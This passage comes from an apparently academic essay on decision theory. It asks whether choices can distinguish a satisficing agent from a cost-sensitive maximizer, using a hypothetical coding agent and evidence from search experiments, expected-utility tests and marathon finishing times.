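The reason for a refusal also matters. The philosopher Chris Tucker imagines two people who sometimes choose a less good option over a better one. Suzy doesn't much care about getting as much of the good as she can, and a good enough option gives her what she really wants. Mary does care, but she has a countervailing reason to take less. Tucker calls Suzy a satisficer and calls what Mary does "motivated submaximization". Cost is a countervailing reason, so a coding agent that declines an expensive improvement may be like Mary. To find out whether it is like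 Suzy, we would have to offer it the improvement at no cost.

### When "enough" is itself a rate

The strongest objection to separating satisficing from limited costs comes from ethics. Classical utilitarianism permits an action only if no available alternative has a better outcome, and critics complain that this demands too much of people. Some utilitarians reply that morality only requires people to do enough, but they define "enough" differently. Michael Slote sets a threshold for how good the outcome must be, while Richard Yetter Chappell limits the burden that morality can require a person to bear.

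Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, argues that neither Slote's threshold for good enough outcomes nor a fixed limit on burdens works by itself. Slote's threshold would let a person choose a merely good enough outcome even when a better one was less burdensome. To argue against a fixed limit on burdens, Weber imagines being stuck on a railway track in front of a full train, able to save himself only by blowing it up. He would die if he let the train come, but he thinks he is obliged to let it. He doesn't think he is obliged to go out in bad weather to give his neighbour some spare flowers, because although the burden is slight, the good it would do is slight too.

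He therefore compares the additional good with the additional burden. For a more burdensome action a with a better outcome than action b, the burden-utility ratio is

(goodness of a − goodness of b) / (burden of a − burden of b).

An action is permissible if and only if both no alternative with an equal or smaller burden has a better outcome and no alternative with a greater burden has a high enough ratio of improvement in outcome to added burden. Weber leaves the exact threshold for this ratio open but argues that it should be constant. If someone is required to give €50 to save one life, and each further €50 saves another, they can be required to keep giving until they have nothing left. Weber notes that each €50 usually hurts more as the giver gets poorer, so if the threshold is constant in terms of welfare, the amount they must give per life falls as their donations mount up.

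This is very close to a tradeoff rate. Suppose we measure the coding agent's good in percentage points and its burden in dollars, and set the threshold at one point per dollar. Raising the chance of success from 98% to 99% for $1.50 gives a ratio of about 0.67, so the agent may refuse. At $0.60 the ratio is about 1.67, so it must pay. The maximizer with V = 100 and k = 1 makes the same two choices. Weber calls his view "ratio satisficing utilitarianism". If he is right about what "enough" means, refusing to pay more than a certain rate seems to be exactly what makes an agent a satisficer.

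But Weber's ratio is the least that a person must be willing to bear for a given amount of good, whereas the tradeoff rate is the most that an agent will bear. A saint who always bears whatever is needed to bring about the best outcome has no finite rate, yet everything the saint does is permissible because no better outcome is available. A miser who would pay €10 to save a life but not €50 has a finite rate but falls short of Weber's standard. A finite rate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for doing enough in Weber's sense.

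A maximizer can also satisfy Weber's criterion. Suppose an agent scores each option by the goodness of its outcome minus a penalty for the agent's burden, with the penalty per unit of burden equal to Weber's threshold. If the agent always picks the highest score, then apart from ties it never passes up an improvement that the criterion requires, because that improvement would have raised the score. Weber's theory is about what is morally permissible, which he connects with when blame is appropriate. He does not present it as a rival to maximizing, and he says it is compatible with a fully utilitarian account of what people have most reason to do overall.

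Weber's first condition also excludes some agents that Simon's definition includes. An agent that takes the first acceptable option may miss a better one that costs no more, and the condition rules out that choice.

The objection does show that whether an agent settles for less than the best depends on what we measure. A coding agent that stays at 98% when it could pay $1.50 for 99% has settled for less if we measure only its chance of success, but it has chosen the best option if we measure 100p − c. Someone who uses "satisficer" for any agent that stops short of the highest p can call this agent a satisficer because it refused to pay. They would then need another word for Simon's agent, and the refusal would still not show whether this agent was weighing the cost or had found a plan that was good enough.

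## When satisficers and maximizers make the same choices

### Four offers

An agent's purchases can be as hard to interpret as its refusals. Suppose the coding agent has a patch with an 80% chance of working, and it will pay up to $15, or $1 per percentage point, for tests that raise the chance to 95%. The agent could be the maximizer with V = 100 and k = 1, or a satisficer that wants at least a 95% chance of success and will spend at most $15 to get it.

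Three more offers separate these two agents. Each offer stands alone, so the agent can't combine it with a later purchase.

| Offer | Maximizer pays up to | Satisficer pays up to |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 95% | $15 | $15 |
| 80% to 90% | $10 | $0 |
| 80% to 99% | $19 | $15 |
| 95% to 99% | $4 | $0 |

The satisficer will spend nothing to reach 90% success, which is below its level, or to improve on 95%, which already meets it. It will spend as much for 99% as for 95%, because both meet its level and its budget is the same.

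Someone who made only the first offer would report a finite rate but couldn't tell which agent they had measured. The same problem arises with other numbers. If the satisficer's budget were $30, the first offer would reveal a rate of $2 per point, and a maximizer with V = 200 would pay the same. Any single willingness to pay fits both a maximizer with the right ratio of V to k and a satisficer with the right budget and an aspiration level above the old chance of success but no higher than the new one.

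The two agents would also be harder to tell apart in ordinary work than in the table, because an agent usually faces one price at a time. Both buy the improvement from 80% to 99% at $12, and neither buys it at $25. Their choices differ only when the price is above $15 and no more than $19.

### Searching at a price

An agent often has to search for better options, which uses resources, instead of being offered an improvement on known terms. Simon developed his account of satisficing for this kind of situation, but a maximizer can follow the same rule of taking the first option that is good enough.

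Suppose the coding agent writes one patch after another and tests each to learn its quality. Each patch's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, regardless of the quality of earlier patches. Each attempt costs s, in the same units as quality, and the agent can always go back to its best patch so far.

Let x be the quality of that best patch. The next one beats it with probability 1 − x, and when it does, the average improvement is half the remaining distance, (1 − x)/2. The expected gain from another attempt is therefore

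(1 − x) × (1 − x)/2 = (1 − x)²/2.

The agent should continue as long as this is more than s. The gain and the cost are equal when x reaches

R = 1 − √(2s).

R is the reservation value, the value at which an optimal searcher stops looking. If s is 0.02, R is 0.8, and the agent needs five attempts on average to reach it. If s is 0.005, R is 0.9, and it needs ten.

This calculation looks only one attempt ahead, but looking further ahead gives the same answer. Dean's lecture slides, *Search and Satisficing* (2017), show this by working backwards through the choices of a buyer in a car lot. If there is one car left to inspect, the buyer should inspect it only if the best car so far is worth less than R. If there are two left and the best so far is worth less than R, the buyer should carry on, because even a single inspection is worth its cost. If the best so far is worth more than R, the buyer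 would stop after the next car whatever it was like, so the next inspection is worth no more than if it were the last, and the buyer should stop now. The same reasoning works for any larger number of cars, so R doesn't depend on how many are in the lot. Dean cautions that the argument needs specific assumptions, including that the buyer already knows how the quality of the cars varies and learns nothing more about it while looking.

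Simon's satisficer stops at the first option that reaches a fixed level. When the cost s is 0.02, a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 makes the same choice as the maximizer for every possible sequence of patches, so we could not tell them apart from even a very long record of choices at that cost.

If the cost of an attempt falls to 0.005, the satisficer still accepts a patch of quality 0.85, but the maximizer keeps trying until it gets one of at least 0.9. They would make the same choices again if the satisficer's aspiration level rose to 0.9. But a lower cost doesn't change the quality of the patches, so an aspiration level that responded only to the offers received, like that of Simon's house seller, would stay at 0.8.

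A change in the cost of looking is more useful for telling a satisficer from a maximizer than a change in the quality of the options. If every car in the lot became $500 better, the maximizer's reservation value would rise by exactly $500, and the satisficer's aspiration level would probably drift up too as it saw better cars.

### The same stopping point for different reasons

Simon knew that the two procedures could coincide. In a 1972 passage quoted in *Satisficing decision procedure and optimal consumption-leisure choice* (Malakhov, 2012), he wrote that one can often turn a satisficing procedure into an optimizing one by adding a rule "for fixing the aspiration level optimally". For the patches, that rule is R = 1 − √(2s).

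Malakhov draws the much stronger conclusion that consumers who accept a satisfactory price automatically balance the cost of further search against its benefit. He imagines two shoppers on low wages in an expensive suit shop. One leaves to look elsewhere or wait for the sales, and the other buys a suit immediately. He considers both choices optimal. The impatient shopper will wear the suit so often that it soon becomes shabby or goes out of fashion, and in his model this shorter period of use raises the cost of further search enough to justify the high price.

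Perhaps it does, but the purchase is not evidence for that. We would have to find out how long each shopper actually wears the suit. If we instead infer that time from the price the shopper accepted, every purchase will appear optimal.

Schmidtz accepts that the two rules may stop a search at the same point but denies that this makes them the same rule. An optimizer stops because it believes that looking further would cost more than it is worth. To judge this, it must estimate its chance of finding something better, the value of finding it and the cost of looking. A satisficer only needs to know whether what it has is good enough. In Schmidtz's example, a person in a cafeteria line takes the first meal that seems nutritious and tasty enough. An optimizer might take the same meal for a different reason. Schmidtz argues that we can treat satisficing as a subtle kind of optimizing only by crediting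 people with calculations they often don't make and information they often don't have.

We can test for this difference in information. Suppose the coding agent has a patch of quality 0.85, and we tell it that further attempts will cost 0.005 instead of 0.02. An optimizer uses this information and starts looking again. A satisficer with a level of 0.8 has no reason to, because its patch is already good enough.

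An agent can satisfice in one part of its work to maximize over the whole. Schmidtz gives the example of choosing toothpaste. If the best brand is only slightly better than a satisfactory one, a person who wants life as a whole to go as well as possible should take the satisfactory one and get on with other things. Even working out the best time to stop comparing brands may require information that isn't worth gathering. Similarly, a coding agent with a hundred bugs to fix might accept the first decent patch for each because that lets it fix the most bugs. Whether we call it a satisficer depends on whether we are looking at one bug or all hundred.

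### Recording choices before they are final

Researchers testing for satisficing usually can't see what information a person is using, and the person's final choices are poor evidence. Dean explains that if a satisficer always examines options in the same order, its choices also fit utility maximization. For example, the satisficer that wants a 95% chance of success might always consider its plans in the order patch, reviewer, debugging, rewrite. It hires the reviewer if it can, debugs if there is no reviewer, and rewrites the module if neither is available. It submits the patch, which has a 90% chance of success, only if no other plan is available. An agent that sees every plan at once and ranks the reviewer first, debugging second, the rewrite third and the patch last would make the same choices.

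Changing the order of the options could distinguish the satisficer from the agent with the fixed ranking, but not from an optimal searcher. If debugging came before the reviewer, the satisficer would debug, while the agent with the fixed ranking would still hire the reviewer. An optimal searcher also takes the first option above its reservation value, so its choice depends on the order too. Sensitivity to order can therefore show that an agent stopped before it had examined everything, but not why it stopped.

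If the order in which the agent sees the options varies and nobody records it, satisficing fits any choices. We can assume that every option was good enough and that the agent took the first one it saw.

Caplin, Dean and Martin found a way to observe more of the search in their 2011 paper *Search and Satisficing* (also the title of Dean's slides). They gave students at New York University lists of sums written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". Each sum's value was its prize in dollars, so everyone agreed on which option was best, but finding it took effort. The lists contained 10, 20 or 40 sums, each with three or seven additions and subtractions. In an ordinary version of the task, with no time limit, 22 students made 657 choices and missed the best sum almost 38% of the time. On the hardest lists, with 40 sums of seven operations, they missed it 65% of the time.

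The researchers then gave 76 other students the same kinds of list but recorded their provisional choices. Students could select any sum at any time and switch as often as they liked. The sum a student had selected at a random moment within two minutes counted as their choice, and they learned which moment only after the round ended. Students therefore had reason to keep the best sum found so far selected at all times. In a later survey, 58 of the 76 said directly that they had always done so.

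For 68 of the students, switches went to more valuable sums much more consistently than random switching would have produced. This is what we would expect if they worked out the sums one at a time and kept the best. From their decisions to stop or continue, the researchers estimated the value at which students stopped searching each kind of list:

| Sums in the list | Three operations each | Seven operations each |
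|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These levels correctly described about 86% of the decisions to stop or continue for the simpler sums and 78% for the harder ones. Random stopping would have matched the levels half the time. The students don't seem to have searched for a fixed time instead, because those whose first sum was valuable stopped quickly.

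Caplin and colleagues also considered whether students had examined every sum but made mistakes in their arithmetic. They estimated how large the mistakes would have to be and then simulated the choices. On the hardest lists, the simulated students missed the best sum 44% of the time, while the real ones missed it 81% of the time.

None of this distinguishes satisficers from optimal searchers, who also stop at a fixed level in the ordinary task. The useful evidence is how the students' stopping level changed with the kind of list. Harder sums take more effort, so an optimal searcher should settle for less when the sums are harder, and the students did. But the length of the list should not affect an optimal searcher's stopping level, and the students held out for much more when the list was longer.

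In the ordinary task, the stopping level for the simpler sums was $10.05 in lists of 10 and $16.38 in lists of 40. The researchers drew the prizes from a distribution with mostly small values and an average of about $4, and they showed the students a graph of it. If the students valued every dollar equally, optimal search would produce these levels only if working out a sum cost them the equivalent of about 32 cents in a short list and 6 cents in a long one, even though the sums were equally difficult in both.

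Optimal search also fails to explain the students' behaviour in the version with the random moment. As the two minutes passed, the moment was more likely to have gone by already, so further searching was less likely to affect the prize. An optimal searcher's level should therefore fall during the round, but a model with a falling level described the students no better than one with a fixed level. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students were using satisficing as a rule of thumb. In everyday life, looking further through a long list may help people learn what is available, and the students may have kept this habit even though they already knew how the prizes varied.

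That is reasonable evidence against finely calculated search, but the students may still have weighed costs, since their levels fell when the sums were harder.

The provisional choices also showed the order in which students searched. About half of the students (53%) tended to work from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best sum was near the bottom. In another experiment, where one list mixed simple and complicated sums, students tended to start with the simple ones. Someone who knows these habits can predict which good options a person is likely to miss.

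We could run a similar experiment with a coding agent. We would tell it that we will stop its work at a random moment and grade whichever patch it prefers at that point, then vary the cost of each attempt and the number of attempts it is allowed. If the quality level at which it stopped changed with the cost but not with the number of attempts, that would favour optimal search.

### An agent that uses both strategies

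The economist Charles Manski asked when an agent that is trying to optimize should satisfice. *When and how to satisfice* (Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin, 2017) sets out his theory and tests it. The agent knows that its possible payoffs lie between a lower bound L and an upper bound U, but it has no probabilities for them, so it can't calculate an expected utility. Instead, it picks the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between the most it could have received and what it actually gets.

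The agent can take an arbitrary option at no cost, or find the best one at cost K. It can also satisfice by choosing an aspiration level and checking, at a smaller cost k, whether any option reaches it. It can repeat this check with a new level as often as it likes. Here k is the cost of each check, not the weight on cost in pV − kc.

The best aspiration level is halfway between the bounds, because either answer then cuts the range in half. If payoffs lie between 0 and 100, the agent first checks for an option worth at least 50. If there is one, it tries 75, and if not, it tries 25. After M rounds it has paid Mk, and the remaining range is (U − L)/2^M wide, so its largest possible regret is

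Mk + (U − L)/2^M.

With k = 5, this is smallest after four rounds, when it equals 20 + 6.25 = 26.25. The agent should therefore satisfice if K, the cost of finding the best option, is above 26.25, and find the best option if K is lower. If K falls from 30 to 20, the agent switches from satisficing to optimizing, although its goal and its way of comparing strategies stay the same. Someone who had watched it only at K = 30 might have classified it as a satisficer.

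Hey and colleagues gave 100 such problems to each of 48 people, with payoffs between 1 and 100 generated by a procedure designed to prevent participants from assigning probabilities to them. The theory correctly predicted which of the three strategies people would use in 56% of the 4,800 decisions. People chose not to investigate about half the time, although this gave them the lowest payoff available and the theory recommended it 17.5% of the time. When the theory recommended paying for the best option, they did so less than 10% of the time.

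The theory did better at predicting how people would satisfice once they had decided to. The halfway rule gives the lower and upper bounds a weight of 0.5 each. People chose levels that gave the lower bound a weight of about 0.44 and the upper bound about 0.55. This supports the halfway rule, but only weakly supports the idea that people minimize their largest regret, because halving a range is an obvious way to search it.

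Participants earned an average of 31.8 units per problem, compared with 24.3 for someone following the theory, so those who departed from it weren't necessarily choosing badly. Hey and colleagues suggest that participants may have had a different objective, such as maximizing expected utility on the mistaken assumption that the payoffs were evenly spread. Participants may also have revised their plans during a problem, whereas Manski's agent commits to a plan at the start. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so a participant who satisficed may have been a maximizer with false beliefs.

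### If every choice maximizes something

There is a more general reason to doubt that choices can separate the two kinds of agent. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. He starts from others' observation that any behaviour, even just twitching, is consistent with maximizing expected utility for some utility function. He argues that fitting the mathematics of expected utility therefore does not show that a system pursues goals in the ordinary sense.

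Such a function is easy to construct if utility can depend on the whole history of the world, including the agent's own actions. At each step, we give the agent one point if it does what its program makes it do in that situation, and zero otherwise. No other behaviour could score higher. The satisficer in the table of four offers earns a point when it pays $15 to go from 80% to 95%, and another when it refuses to pay anything to go from 95% to 99%, so it maximizes this function perfectly. If that is enough to count as a maximizer, then every satisficer is one.

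The observation is correct, but we can't use a function built this way to predict anything, because we have to see what the agent does before we know what to award points for. If the satisficer had paid $4 for the last offer, we would have given it a point for paying. The contrast between satisficers and maximizers is meaningful only if we decide in advance what utility can depend on, such as whether the task succeeds and how much the agent spends.

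An observer can then learn more if the utility function is more constrained. The formula pV − kc leaves only the ratio of V to k open. If an agent pays up to $15 for 15 points, the formula predicts that it will pay up to $10 for 10 points. The satisficer contradicts this prediction because it refuses to pay anything for the 10 points.

But if the cost can take any form, a maximizer can give the same answers as the satisficer in all four rows of the table. Suppose a maximizer has $15 and doesn't mind spending it, but must interrupt its user for approval before spending any, and it considers an interruption as bad as losing 12 percentage points of success. It will pay up to $15 to go from 80% to 95% or from 80% to 99%, because both gains are larger than 12 points. It will pay nothing to go from 80% to 90% or from 95% to 99%, because those gains are smaller.

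A fifth offer, made at 94%, separates them. The satisficer will pay its full $15 for the one point it still needs, while the maximizer won't interrupt its user for a single point. But if utility could also depend on the exact offer the agent had accepted, we could adjust the utility function to fit the fifth answer and every later one.

Satisficing has the same problem if we leave the aspiration level open, because an agent that regards every option as good enough could choose any of them. To test either explanation, we have to fix the aspiration level or the form of the utility function before we see the next choice.

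## Whether the rate changes at an aspiration level

If a coding agent regards a 95% chance of success as good enough, it should value an extra percentage point much more below 95% than above it. We can record this prediction before the agent's next choice, then check how much it gives up per point on each side of 95%. But a maximizer's rate can also change suddenly. Whether the change is evidence against maximizing depends on whether the threshold applies to the result of the task or to the chance of success.

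### Kinks, gradual declines and jumps

To look for a sudden change at 95%, we offer the agent two improvements of equal size, one ending at 95% and one starting there, and repeat the test with smaller and smaller improvements. The agent has a kink at 95% if the two rates stay apart however small the improvements become, and a gradual decline if the rates converge. If the agent pays a lump sum for reaching 95%, however small the last step, it has a jump there, and its rate for the improvement ending at 95% grows without limit as the improvements shrink.

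Suppose one agent pays $5 per point up to 95% and $1 per point after that. A second agent's rate falls steadily from $5 per point at 90% to $1 at 100%. A third pays $1 per point everywhere, plus $20 for any improvement from below 95% to 95% or more. The table gives each agent's rate per point just below and just above 95%.

| Size of each offer | Kink | Gradual decline | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | $5, then $1 | $4, then $2 | $5, then $1 |
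| 1 point | $5, then $1 | $3.20, then $2.80 | $21, then $1 |
| 0.1 points | $5, then $1 | $3.02, then $2.98 | $201, then $1 |

With five-point offers, we can't tell the kink from the jump, and the gradual decline looks like a rate that halves at 95%. With one-point offers, we can tell all three apart. Even with very small offers, we can't prove that there is a kink, because the rate might fall smoothly within a hundredth of a point, but we can show how narrow the change must be.

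For the satisficer that wants a 95% chance of success and will spend up to $15, the value of a higher chance jumps at 95%. It would pay $15 to go from 94% to 95%, and it would also pay $15 to go from 94.9% to 95%.

The cost can also produce a kink. Suppose a maximizer with V = 100 has a $50 testing allowance. It loses 0.2 for each dollar it spends from the allowance and 1 for each dollar after that. Each percentage point is worth 1, so from a start of 85% it will pay up to $50 to reach 95% and up to $51 to reach 96%. Someone who made every offer from 85% would see the rate drop from $5 to $1 per point at 95% and could mistake 95% for an aspiration level. From a start of 80%, however, the drop would come at 90%. The pair of separate offers avoids this mistake because each begins with a full allowance, so the agent pays $5 for the point before 95% and $5 for the point after it.

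### A threshold on the result

Now suppose the agent cares how many of the user's 100 tests the repair passes. Each passed test adds 1 unit of utility, passing at least 95 adds another 50, and each dollar spent subtracts 1. The agent will pay up to $1 for a guaranteed improvement from 93 passed tests to 94, $51 from 94 to 95, and $1 from 95 to 96. Its rate changes abruptly at an aspiration level even though it is a maximizer.

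Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility*, worked out the general case. Their model adds the overall probabilities of success and failure, relative to an aspiration level, to ordinary expected utility. For the coding agent, this means scoring a plan by

(average number of tests passed) + 50 × (chance of passing at least 95).

This score is the expected value of a utility function that equals the number of tests passed if that number is below 95, and the number plus 50 if it is 95 or more. Diecidue and van de Ven show that their model is always equivalent to expected utility with a utility function that jumps. A step utility is the special case in which the function is flat on both sides of the jump.

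Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow such a function. The continuity axiom concerns mixtures of outcomes, and a utility function with a jump satisfies it. Alaoui and Penta (2022) note in *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure* that the axioms do not require utility to be continuous or to curve in any particular way. If more is always better, utility has to rise, but it can bend or jump as it does.

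Alaoui and Penta study agents that separate success from failure at some threshold, and they look for the threshold's effect in the risks these agents take. The agent with the bonus of 50, for example, seeks risk when success is unlikely and avoids it when success is likely. Suppose it can choose between a gamble that passes either 90 or 100 tests and the average of that gamble for certain. If the chance of 100 is 30%, the average is 93 tests, which is a failure, so the agent prefers the gamble (a utility of 108 against 93). If the chance is 70%, the average is 97 tests, which is a success, so it prefers the certain result (147 against 132).

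Alaoui and Penta define several attitudes to success and failure by reversals like this one. In prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, and their value curve is steeper for losses, with a kink at the reference point. Alaoui and Penta show that an agent that satisfies all the standard axioms of expected utility can have a curve of this shape, although economists usually treat the two theories as rivals.

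A threshold may also reflect the agent's circumstances. Aristidou et al. (2025) argue that aspirational utility arises whenever the goods people buy are not perfectly divisible. Someone saving for a $10,000 car may get little from the 9,999th dollar and a great deal from the 10,000th. Similarly, a coding agent might work for a user who throws away any repair that passes fewer than 95 tests.

A test can easily miss a jump in utility by looking for it at the wrong aspiration level. Researchers often assume that people have an aspiration level at zero, the line between winning and losing money. Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015), in *No aspiration to win?*, looked for a jump there in two experiments and found no support for it. Their participants may still have had aspiration levels elsewhere, perhaps a different one for each person.

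### The straight-line test

A threshold on the chance of success is harder to reconcile with maximizing. To see why, we fix the cost and ask how high the chance of success must be to justify it.

Suppose the coding agent has a free plan that succeeds with probability p. We offer to replace it with a plan that costs $5 and succeeds with probability q, and we look for the q at which the agent is indifferent. There are four possible outcomes, because the agent may succeed or fail, and may have paid or not. If u is the agent's utility, an expected-utility maximizer is indifferent when

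p × u(free success) + (1 − p) × u(free failure) = q × u(paid success) + (1 − q) × u(paid failure).

Solving for q gives

q = A + Bp,

where

A = [u(free failure) − u(paid failure)] / [u(paid success) − u(paid failure)],

B = [u(free success) − u(free failure)] / [u(paid success) − u(paid failure)].

The four utilities are fixed numbers, so A and B are too. If we plot q against p, every maximizer that prefers success to failure gives an upward-sloping straight line until q reaches 100%. The line is straight because expected utility is an average, so each percentage point of probability moved from failure to success raises it by the same amount, wherever the agent starts.

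With V = 100 and k = 1, success is worth 100 without the cost and 95 with it, while failure is worth 0 without the cost and −5 with it. Then A is 5/100 and B is 1, so the agent needs the probability of success to rise by five percentage points to offset the cost, whatever the starting probability.

The derivation doesn't assume that costs and success contribute separately to utility. Suppose another maximizer especially dislikes paying for a repair that fails, so its utility for a paid failure is −30 instead of −5. Its A is then 30/125 and its B is 100/125, so its line is 24 points plus 0.8p. The table compares these two maximizers with an agent that demands a 95% chance of success from any lower starting chance.

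| Free chance of success | Maximizer with V = 100, k = 1 | Maximizer that hates waste | Agent that demands 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 64% | 95% |
| 70% | 75% | 80% | 95% |
| 80% | 85% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% | 95% |

The last column is also a straight line, but a flat one. If a 95% chance for $5 is exactly as good as either a free 50% chance or a free 90% chance, then the two free chances are equally good. A maximizer would value them equally only if it didn't care whether a free plan succeeded. It would then give the same answer from every starting chance, and would be just as willing to swap a free 99% chance for a 95% chance that cost $5. The agent that demands 95% keeps its free 99%, so its answers are flat up to 95% and then stop, which no maximizer's answers do.

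A milder drop in the rate also bends the line. The agent that pays $5 per point up to 95% and $1 per point after that is an example. For $5, it wants one more point from any start up to 94%, so from 94% it wants 95%. From 94.5% it wants 97.5%, because the half point up to 95% is worth only $2.50 and it takes two and a half more points to make up the other $2.50. From 95% it wants 100%. On a graph of these answers against the starting points, the line becomes five times as steep at a start of 94%.

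The test also doesn't flag some agents that might otherwise look like satisficers. In the model behind the value of a statistical life, a person's tradeoff rate falls as their chance of survival rises, but the test still produces a straight line, with a slope above 1.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, gave a similar test to 76 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego. In one set of questions, a gamble paid $10 with probability p and $30 otherwise. The students chose between it and a series of gambles that paid $30 or nothing, which showed what chance of $30 they considered just as good. The same algebra predicts a straight line, but here it slopes downwards because p is the chance of the smaller prize. The researchers used eight values of p and three pairs of prizes, and paid each student for one randomly chosen decision.

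For most values of p, the students' average answers were close to the line. When the chance of getting only $10 rose from 25% to 50% and then to 75%, the average answer fell from 82% to 71% and then to 61%. A certain $10 should have given about 50%, but the average was 54%, slightly higher than for a 95% chance of $10 and a 5% chance of $30. By this measure, the students valued a sure $10 more than a gamble that could not pay less than $10 and might pay $30. Expected utility's predictions failed for about 40% of the students at probabilities of 95% and above. With prizes of $10 and $50, however, the average answers stayed on the line for every value of p.

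A broken line shows that the agent isn't maximizing expected utility over the four outcomes. It does not by itself identify a satisficer, since these students had no task to complete and no obvious level to aim for, so we also have to look at where and how the line breaks.

### Marathon runners

Marathon times provide some of the clearest evidence that people have aspiration levels. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Allen, Dechow and colleagues (2014) collected 9,524,071 finishing times (9,789,093 in the version published in 2017) from 1970 to 2013, mostly from races in the United States. About 30% more runners finished in the last minute before four hours (92,970) than in the minute after (71,682). At three hours the difference was 51%. The same pattern appeared at the half-hour marks and, more weakly, at many of the ten-minute marks. If runners only wanted to go faster, the number of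 finishers should change smoothly from one minute to the next.

Some runners planned for round-number times, since finishers were already bunched at halfway at the split times that put them on course for one. Others made an extra effort near the end. Most runners slow down over the last 2.2 kilometres, but those on course for a time close to four hours slowed by 6–8% from their earlier pace, while those on course to finish ten minutes faster or slower slowed by about 8–11%.

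Runners also seem to adopt new goals during a race. At the 2007 Chicago Marathon, when the temperature approached 90 degrees Fahrenheit, they ran the second half 29% slower than the first, compared with 11% in other years. Most had presumably given up on their original goals, yet unusually many still finished just under 4:00, 4:30 and 5:00. Simon's house seller similarly lowers the acceptable price.

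All this is good evidence that round numbers matter to runners, but it doesn't show that runners satisfice. Allen and colleagues explain the bunching with a model in which every runner chooses the finishing time that maximizes benefit minus the cost of effort. The benefit can jump at the goal, have a kink there, or flatten beyond it, and any one of these is enough to produce bunching.

The kink is the least obvious of the three. Suppose each minute saved is worth 2.25 to a runner slower than four hours and 1 to a faster one. (The ratio is Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of how much more losses matter than gains, and Allen and colleagues use it in their simulations.) Runners keep speeding up as long as the next minute saved is worth more than the effort it takes. If that effort is 0.8 near the four-hour mark, a runner finishes in under four hours, and if it is 3, she finishes in over four.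 Everyone for whom it is between 1 and 2.25 finishes at four hours, which is why the times cluster there.

A jump produces a similar pile of finishing times, but it motivates only the runners who can still reach the goal, whereas a kink motivates everyone behind the goal. A satisficing runner who aimed for four hours and eased off once that was safe would also add to the pile. We can't tell from the finishing times whether satisficers or cost-sensitive maximizers are more common, because both can have a threshold on the result. To use the straight-line test, we would have to offer runners different *chances* of beating four hours.

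### Kinks with other causes

The straight-line test can also give a misleading result, because an agent's answers may bend or flatten for at least four reasons unrelated to an aspiration level on the chance of success.

Andreoni and Sprenger's students illustrate one of these, the extra weight people give to certainty. An agent with this taste gives up more for the last step to 100%, so its rate changes abruptly there. An aspiration level of 95% would make the agent give up less above 95%, so each effect could hide the other. To control for this, we can look for a bend where every chance of success, free or offered, is well below 95%. If the line bends at 75%, a taste for certainty is an unlikely explanation. An agent whose aspiration level is 95% won't show a bend in that range, so we need to give it closely spaced offers between 90% and 100% to see whether its rate rises or falls.

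Widely spaced offers can make a maximizer look as if it has an aspiration level. Most of the choices in Andreoni and Sprenger's lists moved in steps of five percentage points, so the researchers knew each student's answer only to within a range, and analysed it as a range. Suppose we give a similar list to the maximizer that always wants five more points for its $5. From free chances of 86%, 87%, 88%, 89% and 90%, it needs between 91% and 95%. If the list offers only 85%, 90%, 95% and 100%, it answers 95% all five times, exactly like an agent that demands 95%. We can tell the two apart by moving the list to 87%, 92% and 97%. The maximizer then answers 92% from the two lowest starts and 97% from the others, while the agent that demands 95% answers 97% every time. The same problem arises when we fix the improvement and raise the price in large steps.

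The agent may also round its own estimates. A maximizer that pays $1 per point but rounds every chance to the nearest 5% will pay $5 to go from 92% to 93%, which it treats as 90% to 95%, and then nothing to go from 93% to 97%. Allen and colleagues had a similar problem because people tend to round the finishing times they report, which could produce bunching on its own. They therefore used official race results, many recorded by electronic chips the runners wore. For the coding agent, we could state each chance as a count, such as 932 successes in 1,000 trial runs, and check whether the rate also changes abruptly at other levels. Rounding to the nearest 5% produces an abrupt change every five points, whereas a single aspiration level produces only one.

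The remaining cause is a target in the agent's instructions. If the prompt says "make sure you are 95% confident", a bend at 95% may show only that the agent follows instructions. We should leave the number out, or change it to 83% and see whether the bend moves.

A target is especially misleading if reaching it brings some other benefit. The Boston Marathon admits most of its runners based on their times in other races, and its qualifying times are round numbers, so Allen and colleagues had to consider whether runners were trying to qualify. When they excluded runners for whom 3:10 was a qualifying time, the excess of finishers just before 3:10 fell from 7.2% to 5.0%. But three hours had not been a qualifying time for anyone since 1989, and the bunching was strongest there.

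For the coding agent, the equivalent would be a user who rejects any patch that the agent reports as less than 95% likely to work. An honest maximizer would have good reason to insist on 95%, because at 94% its patch would never be used. In the straight-line test, it would look just like the agent that demands 95%. The derivation assumed only four outcomes, and this user adds a fifth, in which a working patch is rejected because the agent wasn't confident enough in it. To rule this out, we would have to tell the agent that the user will run the patch whatever confidence it reports, and make sure it believes us.

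## Whether willingness to pay falls to zero once the threshold is met

A satisficer that wants a 95% chance of success should pay nothing for a better chance once it has 95%. This is a stronger prediction than a kink in willingness to pay, since an agent with a kink may keep paying at a lower rate. The maximizer with V = 100 and k = 1 will pay up to $4 to go from 95% to 99%. A maximizer that values success a hundredth as much will still pay up to 4 cents for the same improvement.

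We have to find the threshold before we test the prediction. A satisficer with a 95% threshold also pays nothing to go from 80% to 90%, because 90% is still too low, so a refusal to pay doesn't by itself show that the threshold has been met. If the satisficer will pay $15 to go from 94% to 95%, the next offer should start at 95%.

### Why nobody can observe a zero

Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of success and refuses to pay one cent for four more percentage points. Its willingness to pay must be below a quarter of a cent per point, but it could still be above zero. A maximizer that valued success at less than 25 cents would also refuse. If the agent refused a price of a tenth of a cent too, the limit would be lower but still above zero.

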